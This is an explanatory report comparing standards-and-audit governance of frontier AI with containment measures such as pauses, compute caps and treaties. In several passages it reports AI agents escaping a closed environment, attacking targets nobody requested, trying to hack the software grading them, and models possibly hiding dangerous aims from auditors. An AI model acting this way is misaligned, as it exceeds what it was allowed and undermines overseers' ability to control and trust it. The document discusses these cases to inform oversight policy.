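# Governing frontier AI through standards and audits rather than containment: feasibility and international coordination

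## Standards, audits and containment: what the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Proposals for governing it take two broad approaches, steering and containment. Under steering, development continues, and governments or industry bodies shape it by writing technical standards, having outsiders check developers against them, and attaching consequences to the results. Under containment, governments, or developers acting together, try to keep the ability to limit, halt or withhold the technology, for instance through bans, pauses or limits on computing power. Many proposals mix the two, and imprecise terms make this harder to see. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its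 flaws) interchangeably, and warned that this leads them to expect different things from the same exercise.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without being changed, because better ones arrive. They chose capability over computing power or research spending because it bears more directly on risk. Their proposals mostly leave aside open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

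### An office coffee pot

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. Suppose, for example, that an American employer buys an electric coffee pot for the office. Federal rules require independent approval for most electric equipment in workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces those rules, explains who does what in *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010).

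US standards bodies write technical standards, which are published specifications of what a product, process or measurement must satisfy. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the maker can choose any material that passes. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, so the maker could not use stainless steel even if it worked better. For AI, a performance standard would require a model to withstand a fixed set of attempts to extract weapons advice, while a design standard would require the developer to train it in one particular way.

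*Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes requirements, which contain "shall", from guidelines, which tend to contain "should" or "may". An auditor can fail a company for breaking a requirement. NTIA cautioned that guidelines alone do not amount to a compliance regime.

Once a standard exists, an independent laboratory tests a sample of the pot. A test in this sense measures something, such as the temperature of the casing, but does not certify anything. AI researchers usually use the term "evaluation", which Brundage and colleagues apply to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. For example, counting how often a model helps with a simulated cyberattack is an evaluation.

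The international definition, which Carnahan and Phelps reproduce, describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining records and other facts and assessing objectively how far they meet specified requirements. An accountant going through a company's books works this way. An auditor at an AI developer might want to know how the model scored, but also whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run and who inside it could have overruled a bad result.

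Brundage and colleagues describe audits that combine evaluation against relevant standards with verification, by which they mean confirming that a specific claim or commitment holds, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Verification is harder between states, or with any party that may wish to cheat. The auditor is a third party, independent of both the developer and its customers, with deep access to non-public information. Audits vary widely in how much confidence they justify, and Brundage and colleagues propose grading them on this basis.

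If the sample coffee pot passes, the laboratory inspects the factory and then issues a certification, a third party's formal statement that the product meets the standard. The maker may then put the laboratory's mark on every pot. Manufacturers can also vouch for their own goods through a supplier's declaration of conformity. According to Carnahan and Phelps, that route generally suits cases where a failure would have minor consequences, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it.

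Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor is itself competent and independent. OSHA plays much the same role for workplace products, recognising each laboratory for a listed set of test standards and re-examining it regularly. If a laboratory certifies a product to a standard outside its list, the approval is not valid, however careful the work.

### Four links in a chain

The system that governs the pot has four parts. A standard sets the requirement, testing and factory inspection produce evidence, and the laboratory judges that evidence against the standard. The fourth part is a consequence for noncompliance. An employer who uses an unapproved pot is breaking the rules and must replace it or get it approved. Governing frontier AI through standards and audits depends on the same four parts, any of which can be missing.

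The standard may be missing or may cover the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not meet it, no matter how well the laboratory does its job. NTIA found in 2024 that AI had too few agreed technical standards, especially for evaluating large general-purpose models, and that this made audits less useful. It also found that some standards describe how to measure a risk without setting the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Customers cannot assume that a company that fully complies with such a standard has the risk under control.

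Assessors who see only what a company chooses to show them have too little evidence. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, and that outsiders can rarely tell from these exactly how a test was run or whether the company softened a bad finding.

An assessment is unreliable when the assessor lacks independence or competence. Companies that assess their own work lack independence, and outside assessors can lack either, so someone has to check them too. OSHA, for example, warns employers about counterfeit certification marks and about genuine marks from laboratories that are not recognized for that type of product.

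Without a consequence for noncompliance, the other links produce little more than a document. NTIA concluded that separate legal or regulatory requirements must set norms and compel adherence, because standards bodies are reluctant to settle policy and value questions. Carnahan and Phelps note that US regulators back third-party testing of children's products with civil and criminal penalties, import surveillance and a recall system.

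An approval also has to remain accurate over time, which is easier to ensure for an appliance than for an AI model. Changing an approved product voids its approval, and laboratories periodically return to the factory to confirm that the goods being made are identical to the one they tested. A coffee pot may stay the same for years, but AI developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users keep finding new uses for both. Brundage and colleagues expect that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

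As Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of the AI developer OpenAI, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence (AI that goes far beyond human performance) may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. As a common measure, they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They had outlined a standard and one possible kind of evidence, but they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

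### What containment means

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, made containment the central idea of *The Coming Wave*, the 2023 book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. *FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from the book, defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether developers are still working on them or the public already uses them. Suleyman adds that in some circumstances this includes preventing a technology from spreading. Because the definition concerns an ability, a government with the power to shut down AI training would have containment even if it went years without using it.

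*AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023) compares containment to a set of guardrails, made up of interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms. Regulation is essential to it but not enough. Suleyman has a sealed box in mind only for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses "contain" in a narrower engineering sense, to mean securing and controlling an AI system, and distinguishes this from aligning it, or making it care enough about people not to harm them. A developer could contain one model in the engineering sense while no government had any control over the technology as a whole.

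As public policy, containment takes several concrete forms:

- A ban forbids a technology or some use of it. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. Suleyman has backed much smaller bans, such as keeping AI out of election campaigns.
- A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may put into training a model.
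- A pause stops or slows work for a time. It can cover a whole industry or a single company: OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was running.
- Chip controls restrict who can buy the specialised processors on which developers train and run large models. US limits on exports to China are the familiar case.
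- Restrictions on holders limit who may develop or possess a powerful model, whether through licences or by keeping its parameters unpublished. Publication is hard to reverse, since anyone may by then have a copy.

### Where the two approaches overlap

Suleyman's book closes with ten steps toward containment. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs go through them, with some scepticism, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*, a review of the book. In order, the steps are:

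1. technical safety, with a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme;
2. audits, to verify that safety measures work as intended;
3. choke points, such as export controls, to slow development and buy time;
4. makers, meaning that critics should help to build the technology;
5. businesses that join profit to a wider purpose;
6. governments that build technology, set standards and keep expertise in-house;
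7. international agreements, on the model of nuclear treaties;
8. a technical culture that shares its failures openly;
9. popular movements that press for all of this;
10. coherence, so that the other nine reinforce one another.

On Suleyman's list of containment measures, only the choke points, and perhaps parts of a treaty, would directly hold the technology back. The list also includes audits, which come before the choke points, and standard-setting, which appears among the tasks of government. A passage from his book, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, describes containment as "preserving the ability to steer waves". Suleyman therefore treats steering as a large part of containment, and people who contrast the two define containment more narrowly than he does.

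In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman cited today's very safe aircraft as an example of successful containment and credited a strict licensing regime. Aviation is also an obvious model for anyone who wants standards and inspections for AI. Both readings are right, because a licence makes passing an inspection a condition of market access. OSHA's rule likewise works as a ban on an office coffee pot until a laboratory approves it. An AI audit would be a form of control in the same sense if failing it blocked a release.

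Containment also depends on standards and audits. A compute cap needs the same four-link chain: an agreed method of counting computing power, records from the developer, an inspector and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Without that chain, compliance with the cap is voluntary. AI companies also don't divide neatly between the two approaches. Holmes reported in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* that a call by the AI developer Anthropic to slow AI development drew similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026), a coordinated slowdown was on the agenda as world leaders gathered at the UN in September 2026, while OpenAI was asking the US to lead on technical standards.

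A scale is therefore more useful than two categories. The table orders the main policies by how much choice they leave to a developer.

| Policy | What the developer must do | What follows if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Nothing; it may follow the standard if it wishes | Some loss of reputation, perhaps |
| Voluntary certification | Invite an outside check in return for a mark | No mark |
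| Compulsory audit | Let outsiders in and report what they find | A penalty for refusing; a poor result need not stop a release |
| Licence or release gate | Pass an assessment first | No release until it passes |
| Chip controls, limits on holders | Qualify as an approved buyer or holder | No chips, or no model |
| Compute cap | Keep training below a fixed amount of computing power | An order to stop, or a penalty |
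| Pause | Stop for a set time or until it meets a condition | A penalty for continuing |
| Prohibition | Never build or use the technology | A penalty, with no route to approval |

Steering covers the upper rows and containment the lower ones, with the licence in between. One way to tell them apart is whether a developer can earn permission by doing something better, which is possible under a licence but not under a prohibition. A licence whose standard no developer can meet is in effect a prohibition.

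The order is approximate, because a policy's details can move it several rows. A compute cap set far above what any company plans to use constrains nobody, while a compulsory audit may constrain a developer severely if insurers and large customers refuse to deal with it after a bad result. The scale also does not rank the policies by how well they work, which has long been disputed. An unenforceable prohibition may change less than a voluntary standard that most of the industry follows.

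## The arguments for steering AI rather than containing it, and the replies

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants some oversight of frontier AI developers. They disagree about whether outside checks are enough, or whether somebody must also be able to hold the technology back.

### Technologies tend to spread

One argument for steering is that societies have almost never held back a broadly useful technology for long. AI is broadly useful, so a policy of holding it back will probably fail, and governments would do better to shape how people build and use it. Suleyman, the best-known advocate of containment, provides a good list of past failures to hold technologies back. The summary of his book at P2P Foundation includes attempts to restrain the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and efforts by Japan's Tokugawa shogunate and China's Qianlong emperor to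 resist foreign technology, all of which failed in the long run. In a Marketplace (2023) interview, the interviewer suggested that Suleyman was arguing for containment while also showing that it was, to some extent, impossible.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a modern version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build it and bans on open-weight models. They expect the technology to spread despite such policies, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also think these policies do harm while they last, by concentrating AI in a few companies and leaving society unprepared for when others get it. Their alternative is resilience, which means strengthening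 society's ability to absorb and repair harm. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so email filters are a better place to stop the fraud. Resilience also includes incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which would give auditors and regulators more information.

Restrictions that fail in the long run can still last a long time, so the historical record is less damning than it looks. The Tokugawa restrictions on foreign contact lasted more than two centuries, and most advocates of an AI pause would be content with much less. Frontier AI, unlike crossbows, also depends on advanced chips that very few factories can make. Dario Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, credits American export controls with a major part of the US lead in AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and does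 not support a pause, but if he is right about the controls, one containment measure is already slowing some AI development. Cheaper training will weaken the controls, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection gets stronger the longer a restriction has to last.

Resilience also has a weakness, because it works only if someone is left to repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor are comfortable with this because they expect AI to change the world over decades, at the pace that hospitals, courts and companies adopt new tools. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Faster progress in laboratories does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption, but it leaves less time to build defences.

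### What regulators know, and when

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains the fullest version of the argument that regulators know too little early on to set fixed limits. To write a rule that catches a danger, they need to know roughly what form the danger will take. Limits set without that knowledge will burden harmless work and miss the serious risks. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety framework. If a company draws up a rigid list of requirements for future models, he writes, items that hardly matter may well take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping that companies' disclosures would later help legislators write narrower and stricter rules.

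By June 2026 Amodei had decided that there was enough evidence to regulate frontier models, and he proposed doing so much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. This approach is attractive because, unlike a prohibition, it does not have to be right from the start, and regulators can tighten the rules as evidence arrives.

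On the earlier scale, this is a release gate, which is already partway to containment. The aviation comparison also has a weakness, because US regulators delegated much of the safety work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed.

The best reply to Amodei's case for waiting draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which he cites himself. The dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, but by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to manage. Amodei argues for waiting because the effects of AI are still hard to foresee. Waiting would make them clearer, but it would also use up the period when control is easiest. Tightening rules later is safe only if governments can do it faster than the models improve, and Amodei doubts that they are doing so. He notes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that the first policy responses are at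 least a year behind.

### Standards as a second-best

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend a lighter form of steering, in which companies voluntarily adopt private standards. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these goals conflict, so no real institution achieves them all. Rejecting standards for falling short of that ideal would be what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy, and the sensible course is to compare the institutions that are actually available. Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards beat traditional government regulation on decentralisation, use of expertise, speed and reach across borders, and conclude that they are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI.

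Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that their standards are not binding, that industry may capture the bodies that write them, and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy. They think careful design and government support can make these problems manageable.

The precedents are the weakest part of the case for steering AI. Supporters point to the internet, mobile networks, cybersecurity and encryption, where standards have worked well, but many of those standards exist to make products compatible. A phone that ignores the network's standard cannot make calls, so its maker has a strong reason to comply. An AI developer that skips a safety test, however, may gain a month on its competitors and suffer no immediate loss. Security standards are a closer match because customers sometimes insist on them, but those customers mostly want to protect themselves and have much less reason to pay to protect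 strangers from an engineered virus.

Mueller and Yoo also compare standards mainly with conventional regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, and say that a complete comparison would need to include many more arrangements. Their article therefore supports standards over conventional regulation better than it supports steering over containment. Demsetz's warning applies to critics of containment too, because an export control or compute cap that some actors evade can still be better than the alternatives.

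### Keeping the benefits

Supporters of steering also argue that it delays fewer of AI's benefits, which could be very large. A pause delays all of them, while licensing holds back only the models that fail to qualify. If both gave the same protection, steering would clearly be better. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

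Supporters of containment deny that the two approaches offer the same protection. Anyone who thinks advanced AI has a real chance of killing everyone will accept years of delay to reduce that chance, even if many people die whom earlier cures would have saved. The two sides then disagree about how large the risk is and how much each policy reduces it.

Suleyman tries to avoid the choice by building systems for particular fields, with real limits on their autonomy. His example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of a set of notoriously difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. He says doctors solve about 20% at best. But the system reached its score by coordinating general-purpose language models, which makes the example weaker support for his approach than it seems. A freeze on those models would leave today's system in place but would probably slow its successors.

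### Failures that nobody can learn from

Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules. Audits improve in much the same way, as assessors learn what to look for after something goes wrong. If some AI failures would be irreversible, this method cannot protect against them, because no one could write a better standard afterwards.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not really know what goals a system has picked up. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied AI safety for more than two decades. In their view, a system far more capable than people could defeat any attempt to correct it, so whatever method developers use to make it safe must work the first time, although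 they can practise only on weaker systems. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

The natural reply is that industries learn from near misses as well as from disasters. AI had a serious near miss in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the software grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he urged every frontier company to behave as if the incident had been its own. He regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations do not usually give critical work to an untested system, so a badly behaved one should fail somewhere less important first.

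That last point is weaker for a system that can notice when people are watching and adjust its behavior. There may also be little time to learn. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Near misses are useful only if their lessons still apply to much stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the crucial lessons will not, and no experiment on today's models can settle that directly.

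### Respectability for a race

Some critics fear that audits would make matters worse. A company can do well in an audit while taking part in a race that they think nobody should be running. Investors, customers and politicians may then take the result as a sign that development is under control, which makes the race easier to continue.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a similar complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) about Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of adopting good safety practices and getting competitors to copy them. He argues that a company at the front also draws its competitors into the race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, though he thinks Anthropic's record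 vindicates the strategy.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is harsher, although Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit the company. He particularly dislikes the plan for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside AI companies. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at those companies. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

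These are good reasons to distrust a weak audit, but they do not show that the world would be safer without audits. The companies were racing before anyone proposed embedded evaluators. Karpf himself notes that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can threaten large fines, which supports giving AI auditors the same backing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, yet supports mandatory risk assessments, licensed testing and embedded evaluators. Audits can still create false comfort, especially where the public believes they cover more than they do.

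### "You can't steer something you can't control"

This sentence comes from a post by Suleyman on X. *Microsoft AI CEO*, a news article that quotes it, also reports his next point, that containment has to come first because alignment without it amounts to "asking nicely". LatestLY (2026) covered the warning on 11 January 2026.

Suleyman used "containment" in a narrow engineering sense, to mean that developers should limit what a system can do before they try to align it. This is not an argument against audits, and he wants government rules as well. The Independent's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman warns against 'uncontrollable' AI* reports his view that AI could become uncontrollable within a few years without proper regulation.

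The remark can still be made into an argument about governance. An audit finding helps only if somebody can act on it. Nobody has shown how to control a system much more intelligent than its makers, and Suleyman wrote in 2025 that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could reassure him on this. Auditors of such a system might therefore find a danger that no one could stop.

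The reply is that auditors mostly deal with companies, which governments can control. A regulator can block a release or order a training run to stop while the system is still on the developer's computers. This works only if audits start early enough, because a check before public release can't prevent harm from a model that its developer is already using internally.

Suleyman put his position more simply at the end of November 2026. According to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), he said of advanced AI in an interview with Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". Like a compute cap, this rule works only with a strict audit and the power to stop a company whose model fails. Everyone else must also follow it, and Suleyman has acknowledged that less safe versions of superintelligence might be quicker to develop.

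### A treaty, or the threat of sabotage

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an international agreement for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and forbids research leading toward superintelligence. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check what their owners do with them. People could keep using today's AI applications. The researchers acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and open some new paths to authoritarian power, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse.

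Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be developed safely. He says Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this could be done safely. His concern about authoritarian states is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a weaker one to a treaty that also binds China. Such a treaty would depend on whether both governments would sign it and whether inspectors could find a hidden project as training becomes cheaper.

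Even the one-country version has critics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also wonders why Americans should expect to keep control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

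*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using deterrence instead of a treaty to stop states racing to build superintelligence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would see this coming and could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing data centres. No state could therefore expect to win by racing, and the threat of sabotage should deter them all. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want to keep advanced chips and model parameters away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

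Deterrence of this kind needs clear red lines, but progress in AI is much harder to see from outside than a missile silo, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide or bury its data centres, which makes such mistakes more likely. Agreed measurements of AI capabilities, backed by inspections, would make the threat of attack less dangerous, so even this strategy would benefit from something like an international audit.

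### From aircraft rules to a speed limit

Amodei's three essays of 2026 mix the two approaches, and the mixture changed during the year.

In June Amodei wanted checks at home that AI models must pass before release, and containment abroad, with democracies sharing chips and chip-making equipment with each other and denying them to adversaries. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Toda Peace Institute thought he had the scale of the problem right but a coalition of democracies was too narrow to deal with it. It proposed a United Nations process on verification, and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

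In the June essay, however, Amodei also warned that the most powerful systems might, perhaps relatively soon, look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He did not say which measures, or what evidence should trigger them, and thought it too early to adopt them.

By September he wanted a slower pace. Amodei was careful to say that this did not mean halting training. Companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

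1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

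Some of his competitors welcomed this. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees, including senior people at the main Western laboratories, had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

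Others asked who gave the companies the right to decide. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and national governments. The plan's third step is global agreement, but according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

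In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Lifland quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as public releases. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with Amodei's views that a federal law should mostly be a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm.

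Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated how much time these measures would buy. Its median estimates, all highly uncertain, are modest:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

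The estimates for the longer period are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but thinks many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China would allow. He would first pause AI research, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He also prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that apply only once a model crosses a danger threshold, because such thresholds depend on contested judgements about risk.

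Amodei and Lifland thus agree on much of what an auditor should do, but they disagree about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Audits and a moderate limit on the pace of AI development might be enough if it takes a year or two, but would do little more than postpone the danger if it takes decades.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much medical progress to give up for a lower chance of catastrophe. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact:

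- Can audits detect the danger? A release gate protects people only if the tests reveal a dangerous ability or aim in time. If a model can hide either one, a pass means little, and the case for limits that don't depend on test results, such as compute caps, becomes much stronger.
- Do auditors stay independent? Karpf expects money and career prospects to win unless the state steps in. Government inspectors would not remove the problem entirely, since they too may hope for a job in the industry.
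- Do penalties bite? Companies expect enormous profits from frontier AI, so a fine may be just another cost. The power to block a release is a stronger threat, provided that a government is willing to use it against a company it also regards as a national asset.
- Will rival states join? Without China, an American pause could give away the lead, while American audits would leave Chinese models unchecked. Amodei hopes that a strong coalition of democracies will eventually draw others in, whereas MIRI's researchers and Lifland want an agreement with China from the start.

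## How technical standards for frontier AI are written

Auditors need a written standard to audit against, and whoever writes it decides much of what they will look for. In most industries, standards bodies write it. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, report that 45 countries participate in the committee and another 25 observe it.

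### From proposal to legal force

Work on an ISO standard usually starts when a national standards body, such as Britain's BSI, proposes it and enough other members vote to take it on. A working group of experts writes a draft. The committee comments, the group revises, and the national members vote on the result. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends.

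Developing an ISO or IEC standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Even on the shortest schedule, a standard written around today's leading models would probably appear after those models had fallen too far behind the best to count as frontier AI. ISO and IEC have shortcuts, such as voting on a specification that an outside organisation has already finished. Roberts and Ziosi say these are still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and they warn that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

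A published standard is voluntary by itself, but it gains force when a law cites it or customers insist on it. In some supply chains, a few dominant buyers have made certification almost compulsory, but AI companies' customers are spread across so many sectors that no small group has the same power. Trade rules help a little, because the World Trade Organization encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions.

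Company practices can also enter legislation without going through a standards committee. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives the example of model cards, short documents in which a developer describes how it trained a model and what safety measures it took. Model cards began as a voluntary practice, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act now mentions them. But companies choose what to disclose in them. Meta described the training data in the card for its first Llama model but not in the card for its second.

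### Processes, measurements and limits

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and separates those that prescribe a process from those that prescribe an outcome. For frontier AI, measurement standards are a useful third category, because it is much easier to agree on how to measure something than on how much of it to allow.

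A process standard sets out procedures for an organisation to follow. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This voluntary framework describes how a company can identify and manage risks, but it does not specify how safe the product must be.

Measurement standards describe how to test a property. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, for instance, covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when their inputs change. Schiff notes that such documents often do not set numerical thresholds.

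A performance standard also sets the threshold a system must meet. Some of the clearest examples come from China, where TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued requirements for generative AI services in 2024. Under these, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. A national standard based on this work took effect in November 2025. The thresholds are precise partly because the Chinese state has already decided which content is unacceptable, much of it political. They provide little evidence about whether anyone can measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

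Auditors can easily check that a company followed a process standard, but the company may treat the process as a formality. Outcome standards can be hard to audit and easy to game.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a process standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal reviews through which an organisation manages its work on AI. A company can hire an outside certifier to confirm that its system meets the requirements. Roberts and Ziosi list Anthropic and the IT company Infosys among those using the standard, but their interviewees described low adoption of international AI standards generally.

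An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the organisation, not to any model. Suppose a developer assesses the risk that its new model could help someone make a weapon, records a worrying result, and has the responsible executive accept the risk. The certifier might still find every procedure in order, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do and the certifier does not have to test the model.

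The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but rejected it because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in what the management system is for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can include missing a business goal, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

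The certificate still has value, because an auditor will find it much easier to investigate something more serious at a company that keeps records and knows who is responsible for what.

### What can be standardised, when and by whom

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, interviewed 50 experts about standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models. They concluded that traditional bodies such as ISO should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established, and address them mainly through process and management standards. "Leading-edge" problems, such as how to test the newest models, should go to more agile organisations, including industry consortia and government AI safety institutes.

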